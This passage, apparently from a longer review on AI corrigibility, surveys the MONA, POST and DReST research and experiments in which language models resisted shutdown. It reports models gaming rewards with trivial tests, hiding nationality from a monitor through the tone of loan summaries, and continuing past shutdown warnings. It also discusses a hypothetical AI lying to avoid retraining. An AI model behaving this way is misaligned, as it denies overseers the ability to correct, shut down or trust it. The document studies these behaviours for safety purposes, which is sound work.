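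An agent can value conduct in two ways, which can lead it to act differently. Suppose two other robots are about to cut through the private office from the delivery example. Our robot can stop them by closing a door, but it can reach that door only through the office. If it aims to minimize the number of robots that trespass, it goes in, because one trespass is better than two. If it follows the rule "don't enter the office", it stays out and the other two go through.

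The difference remains when only the robot's own conduct counts. Suppose its steering is failing, and it will stray into the office three times this week unless it takes a shortcut through the office to the workshop today. A robot that minimizes its own trespasses takes the shortcut, while a robot that applies its rule to each act separately does not.

Suppose operators plan to retrain an honest AI as a sales assistant that misleads customers, and ask whether it has found any fault in the new training data. It has found none, but falsely reporting one would make them cancel the plan. An AI that wants to minimize the total amount of deception has reason to tell this one lie. An AI with a rule against lying tells the truth, and the retraining goes ahead. The rule makes the AI easier to correct, even when the correction is a mistake. But it covers only lying, so the AI would need another rule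 against resisting in other ways.

Rules about one's own conduct are also less likely than goals to be passed on to successors. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* observed that an AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want the same. But an AI that objects only to doing the killing itself may build a successor without that objection, just as someone disgusted by insects may ask a friend to pick them up.

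Byrnes replied that people's notion of responsibility covers such cases, since anyone who builds a robot to murder a friend is a bad friend. The commenter agreed that this could make a rule much more stable, but thought the versions with the fewest loopholes look more like goals about consequences. A designer who widens a rule to close its loopholes may therefore give the agent back some of its reasons to resist correction.

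### Rewarding results or approving steps

Developers can't simply write a rule about conduct into a neural network. They have to train the network, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. An early step can therefore earn credit for setting up a trick that pays off at the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested an alternative at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods train an agent to maximize different totals:

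- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward for this step, plus the discounted rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step, plus an overseer's approval of the step

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that make sense to the overseer. Apart from the approval, MONA amounts to using a discount factor of 0.

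In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned up to 1 point for valid, correct tests and up to 1 point for a program that passed them. Nothing rewarded the tests for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training and the method compared with it used the same rewards, but only ordinary training also used the program's score to reinforce how the model wrote tests.

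Over ten runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, for instance because they all had the same answer. The programs passed these tests but did badly on a better set that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests.

A second experiment used loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

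In five runs of ordinary training, the model's decisions were better than they could have been without information about nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to pass on that information through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary was favorable, citing a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary was unfavorable, citing the very little disposable income that the same figures left.

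Changing the nationality labels greatly lowered this model's score but barely affected the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

A third experiment used a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the run once it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and earn 2 points, which gave it a higher total if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. Agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

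The approval must not depend on results. In a version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary, and the hidden signals returned. If the overseer watched the whole plan being carried out in the real world before approving its first step, MONA would be the same as ordinary training.

These experiments show that rewarding an agent for steps its overseer approves of can prevent a kind of cheating that rewarding results encourages, even when the overseer can't detect the cheating. The researchers designed the tasks to make such cheating possible, and the two that used a language model had only two steps each. None of the tasks included an off switch. However, Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a model of the agent's incentives, that MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it gains nothing in training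 by disabling a switch that someone might press tomorrow, unless the overseer approves of disabling it.

But MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. A network may also acquire goals that its training didn't reward. MONA can make an agent less capable too, because an overseer wouldn't approve of a brilliant move that no human understands, such as move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. For these reasons, and because cheating was still fairly easy to detect, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

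### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

Companies have also begun to write rules about conduct for their models, such as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft from September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code focuses on human control and that Microsoft intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results on how well such a rule works.

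Under this rule, the delivery robot leaves the parcel on the lobby floor rather than taking it through the office. With the values from the first section, a sum over states leads to the same choice only if the penalty for entering the office exceeds 6. If an urgent parcel raises the value of a handover from 10 to 100, the penalty must exceed 96. A rule that takes priority over the task doesn't need this adjustment.

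The ban on working around the rules also covers cases that a simple penalty would miss, such as asking another robot to carry the parcel through the office. To follow the ban, a model has to recognize what counts as a workaround, and it could learn a flawed idea of what does, just as Byrnes's AI could learn a flawed idea of human control.

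## Can an agent be made neutral about how long it runs?

The methods in the last section require an AI to learn what counts as human control, or as a workaround. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a simpler target, an agent that doesn't care how early or late its operators shut it down. Thornley intends this as a backstop, so it has to work even if the agent's other goals are bad, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

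### Why indifference to shutdown is fragile

The proposal responds to a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Suppose an agent can leave its off switch alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the theorem's six assumptions:

- The agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
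- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better lottery.
- It doesn't mind shifting probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backward.
- It is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the switch.

The agent compares what it expects if someone presses the switch with what it expects if nobody does. According to the theorem, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one, and leave the switch alone only if it has no preference.

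An agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about how long it runs. Suppose the delivery robot is indifferent between ten deliveries followed by an early shutdown and twelve deliveries over a longer run. If the longer run offers a thirteenth delivery, the robot prefers it and has a reason to prevent the early shutdown. Thornley therefore drops the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete.

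### Preferences only within a length

The proposed condition is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory's length is the time until the agent shuts down. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between trajectories of different lengths. The robot may prefer twelve deliveries to ten when both runs end at noon, but it has no preference between a run that ends at noon and one that ends at midnight, however many deliveries each contains.

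"Preference" here is defined by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Grace's objection to this kind of definition matters less here, because Thornley only wants to control what the agent does.

The charity manager from the second section had a similar gap between teaching people to read and helping them live longer, but would have preferred the reading program if the medical program had been bad enough. No improvement or worsening is large enough to make a POST agent prefer one length to another. Thornley compares the condition to the philosopher Ralf Bader's view that we can compare populations of the same size but not populations of different sizes.

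A POST agent chooses at random between lengths, but Thornley argues that this wouldn't make a capable agent resist shutdown at random, because in the real world it never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, so it chooses between lotteries that include the same possible lengths with different probabilities. An agent that gave some length a probability of exactly 0 could never revise that belief and would accept absurd bets on it.

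We therefore need to extend POST to lotteries. Thornley shows that a POST agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths, if it meets three further conditions:

- It prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.
- Its preferences never form a circle.
- If it has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it also has one wherever the case is clearest, when one option is very likely to turn out better and certain not to turn out worse.

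The last two conditions conflict if the agent has any preference of this kind. Thornley constructs six options. Each gives a better result than the next in two of three equally likely cases, and in the third case the two results differ in length. The sixth option compares with the first in the same way, so the agent's preferences would form a circle.

Another condition is that an agent that lacks a preference between several results won't give anything up to shift probability from one to another. Thornley expects competent agents to meet this condition. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavor by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavors, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make pistachio more likely.

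Together, these conditions imply *Neutrality*. If two options have the same possible lengths, and one is at least as good at every length and better at some length, the agent always chooses that one.

### Leaving the switch alone

Suppose the robot's operators may switch it off at noon. The robot can leave the door to its switch open (option X) or give up one delivery to lock it (option Y):

| Option | Deliveries in a short run | Deliveries in a long run | Chance of a short run | Expected deliveries |
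|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: leave the door open | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Y: lock the door | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

A robot that maximizes expected deliveries locks the door. A neutral robot leaves it open, because it then makes 2 deliveries instead of 1 in a short run and 10 instead of 9 in a long one. Locking the door only makes a long run more likely, and the neutral robot won't give up a delivery for that.

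This resembles a well-known mistake. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you later find the windshield intact or smashed, you will wish you had kept the money. But paying makes an intact windshield much more likely, so you should pay. Thornley replies that the argument for keeping the money fails because you prefer having paid for an intact windshield to having saved $10 and found it smashed. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one.

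Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would serve its goals worse at some run length and better at none. Thornley expects this to hold in almost every situation, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could always use for its goals instead. One exception is a paperclip maker that builds its factory on top of its off switch because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests installing several independent switches, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

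### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't settle what to do when one option is better in a short run and another in a long one. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. If it shuts down early, taking the money now is better by $1. If it doesn't, investing is better by $2. Useful agents have to make such choices, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. For any two lotteries X and Y with the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses X if

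Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y),

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given that the run has length l, and the sum covers all the possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. In the example, investing totals 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the money now totals 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

The theorem requires Neutrality, transitivity and the VNM axioms for lotteries over runs of any single length. Because utilities for different lengths have no common scale, designers create one by training the agent to be indifferent between certain even gambles. For example, they can make it indifferent between gaining a dollar in a short run and gaining one in a long run when each length has a probability of 1/2. A weak form of independence keeps the agent indifferent to such exchanges inside a larger lottery.

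The investment example shows how the proof works:

1. Let A be an even gamble between a short run worth 0 and a long run worth 2.5. Investing is as good as A in a short run and better in a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers investing to A.
2. Let B be an even gamble between a short run and a long run that are both worth 1.25. Moving from A to B gains 1.25 in the short run and loses 1.25 in the long run. The common scale makes the agent indifferent to this exchange.
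3. B is better than taking $1 now at both lengths, since 1.25 is more than 1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers B.
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the money now.

When there are more possible lengths, the proof may need many exchanges like the one in step 2.

Designers can weight the lengths unequally. If they count each dollar in a long run nine times as much as a dollar in a short run, the agent acts as if a long run had a 90% probability, but this figure stays the same whatever the agent does. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still make long-term plans but wouldn't give up anything to stay alive.

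### A reward for varying the length

An ordinary MDP can't teach an agent to choose at random, because it always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a different reward function, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent goes through a series of runs in environments that look identical to it, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before. In run i, collecting a coin worth c earns

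λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the largest total the agent could have collected in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction (i−1)/k is the number of times each length would have come up before run i if the agent had chosen all lengths equally often. If the agent has chosen a length more often than that, it earns less for choosing it again. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run count as much as a perfect long one.

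Suppose there are two lengths and two runs, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. It earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns about 0.95 if it repeats the length and about 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember the first run, so it can't deliberately alternate and has to follow the same policy in both. If it chooses a long run with probability p, the chance that the two runs differ in length is 2p(1−p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of at least two runs, a policy that maximizes the expected reward chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible within each length.

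Researchers tested this on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The agents learned the intended behavior, but each trained on only one grid, so the experiment didn't show whether they could apply it elsewhere.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down after two steps, or it can press a button that delays shutdown by one step and reach a coin worth 4.

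Their measure of *neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the example, the agent gets a perfect usefulness score if it collects the coin worth 2 in a short run or the coin worth 4 in a long run.

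The researchers used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, and made sure that no test grid was a rotated, mirrored or shifted version of a training grid. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
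| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21% in every grid would score about 0.75 on neutrality, so that score can still reflect a clear lean toward one length. The higher usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorizing the training grids.

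Cullen and colleagues also gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, written descriptions of such grids with five courses of action to choose from. They trained it on 400 prompts and tested it on 1,000 with higher coin values. When trained with the ordinary reward, the model chose the best long run every time. When trained with DReST, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run the other 564 times.

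But choosing evenly between lengths is only a means of getting an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. In a further test of 100 prompts, the model could influence a human overseer to let it run longer, but only by accepting a worse result at each length. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% after DReST. A neutral agent would never do this, and a model that had merely learned to answer at random would do it about half the time.

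A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this more thoroughly, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After DReST training on 2,048 prompts, both models chose almost evenly between short and long runs on new kinds of tasks and nearly always picked the best run of each length. They were then given 500 prompts of a kind not used in training, in which they could make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score within each length, as locking the door does for the robot.

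| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 to 0.30 | 59% to 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 to 0.23 | 53% to 0% |

Since both probabilities fell well below one half, the models hadn't merely become more random. This is evidence that training on POST can produce Neutrality, as the theory predicts. How safe the result is depends on how we choose the models' answers. If the models always gave their most likely answer, they would almost never give something up to avoid shutdown, but if we sampled their answers, Qwen would still do it nearly a third of the time.

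Extra prompts tested whether the models had learned the right rule. Qwen tended to influence its shutdown when doing so raised its score at every length, was almost indifferent when doing so left its score unchanged, and tended to avoid it when doing so lowered its score. Llama avoided influencing its shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it seems to have learned something closer to an aversion to influencing shutdown than to neutrality.

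These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers have not yet tested DReST on agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

### What a neutral agent still does wrong

A neutral agent ignores how its actions affect the length of its run, even when we would want it to consider this. Suppose it can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it earns the money legally, it has a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100. If it steals, the chance is 1%. The expected totals are $100 for earning legally and $3 for stealing. But for a run of either length, short or long, stealing yields $1 more, so a neutral agent that cares only about the user's balance steals.

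Thornley accepts this as a drawback but replies that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down. The operators can then retrain it to dislike stealing, and do the same for each new fault. This helps with mistakes that people can notice and correct, but not with a first mistake that does permanent damage.

Ignoring shutdown doesn't make the agent ignore other dangers. If "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal, being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. Suppose a robot will receive the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of four steps and a 50% chance of being wrecked and earning nothing, so its expected total is 2. If it waits a step for the traffic to clear, it earns 3, so it waits.

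Thornley's aim is also narrower than corrigibility, which includes repairing a broken off-switch. The repair would take the robot some effort and would only change how likely it is to run for different lengths of time. A robot that satisfies Neutrality would therefore leave the switch broken, unless it values the repair for some other reason.

Resisting shutdown can look better even among runs of the same length, if the agent would learn something from surviving. In another of Thornley's examples, a paperclip maker expects 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one if it allows shutdown, or 0 and 10 if it resists. It expects 10 because resisting successfully would be evidence that it is powerful. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. Neutrality+ with equal weights on the two lengths favors resisting, by a total of 10 to 4.

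Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If a feeble attempt yields 0 and 11, the agent prefers it to a serious one, and the feeble attempt will almost certainly fail. This reply depends on how the agent interprets its own survival, which none of the experiments tested.

A neutral agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. A comment published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out, because extra helpers may be worth having however long the agent runs. But exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and Thornley argues that building capable helpers that aren't neutral would be difficult and easy to notice.

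### Would the agent keep these preferences?

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so they needn't force it to complete its preferences. The incompleteness matters during training, but once deployed the agent would have few gaps to fill anyway, because it chooses only between lotteries with the same possible run lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks all of those when the number of lengths is finite.

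A more serious problem is that neutral agents violate independence. Suppose option A is worth 1 in a short run and 6 in a long one, with a 0.2 chance of a long run. Option B is worth 1 in a short run and 5 in a long one, with a 0.8 chance of a long run. A neutral agent prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin toss comes first. On heads the agent gets the option it chose, and on tails it gets a long run worth 1. The average value of a long run is then about 1.8 if it chose A and 2.8 if it chose B, so before the toss it prefers B.

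No single utility function over histories can represent these choices. They also give the agent a reason to commit itself to B before the toss. B makes a long run more likely, but if the coin lands heads and the agent is still free to choose, it takes A. With equal weights, an agent with Neutrality+ would give up as much as about 0.47 for such a commitment. It could commit itself by building a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf or by changing its own preferences.

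Thornley expects commitments like this to take a lot of resources, and argues that a neutral agent would choose the method that takes the fewest, even if its operators would easily notice and could then shut the agent down. But this is a prediction about the resources future systems will need, and the theorem doesn't rule out a secret commitment that takes few.

Thornley thinks POST is easier to teach than human values because the condition is simple and developers can easily see how long an agent ran. The experiments with small models support this. But agents trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0, so further training with such a reward could undo the training for POST.

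### When a request is part of the history

Thorstad questions whether the theorem behind the proposal shows that dangerous agents would resist shutdown. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than drop it, but if Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather obey. The theorem leaves out preferences that depend on whether a command has been given, because its histories begin with the agent's choice about the switch.

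Suppose instead that the history begins with a person either asking the agent to shut down or saying nothing. A request can change the agent's beliefs, since an urgent one is evidence that continuing would be harmful. It also makes it possible for an agent to prefer "request, then compliance" to "request, then resistance", even if both lead to the same later events. An agent with this preference violates the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

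Thorstad finds some support for this in an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept going in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above all other instructions. In a later test of three leading models, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply.

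The critique shows that the theorem depends on leaving requests out of the history, but not that an agent will care about requests. POST is meant for cases where developers have failed to make it care. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly obedient agent need not be willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who expects it to be willing needs to argue for that. It also isn't enough for an agent to prefer complying once someone has asked, because it may still try to prevent the request, as the last section explained.

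Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality can make an agent forgo large gains. A perfectly neutral agent presses the delay button only half the time, even if pressing it would let the agent collect a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A deployed agent with Neutrality+ needn't choose at random, but it still won't give anything up to run longer. In the example of the locked door, it makes 2.8 deliveries on average instead of 8.2. Operators who want the longer run can leave the robot on, but they can't rely on it to protect itself from thieves or vandals who send the shutdown signal.

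### Incomplete preferences in the human

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also argue for incomplete preferences, but in the human rather than the agent. They study *assistance games*, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot learns from the person's choices and can then carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or let the person decide whether to allow the plan or switch the robot off.

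Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is worth 6, because they will stop a bad plan. If they decide wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should defer only if e is below 0.4.

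Developers usually train such systems on choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare them. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational to the robot. If the charity manager kept switching between literacy and medicine, for example, the robot might estimate e at 0.5 and stop deferring. A robot that allows for incomparable options can recognize that these reversals aren't mistakes.

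This argument gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown, because the robot learns something from the person's decision. A POST agent doesn't need that reason, even if it is wrong about what people want or doesn't care. But an assistance robot can value running longer when people do, so it avoids the problem Thorstad describes.

Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by giving up a different axiom, continuity. They show that if a robot adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of its task, it can't be both useful and reliably easy to shut down. The value of shutting down has to depend on whether the person asked for it, which makes the request part of the history, as Thorstad recommends. They also give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no task is valuable enough to outweigh a request. This priority violates continuity and, like the ordered lists of rewards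 from the third section, can make the robot too cautious.
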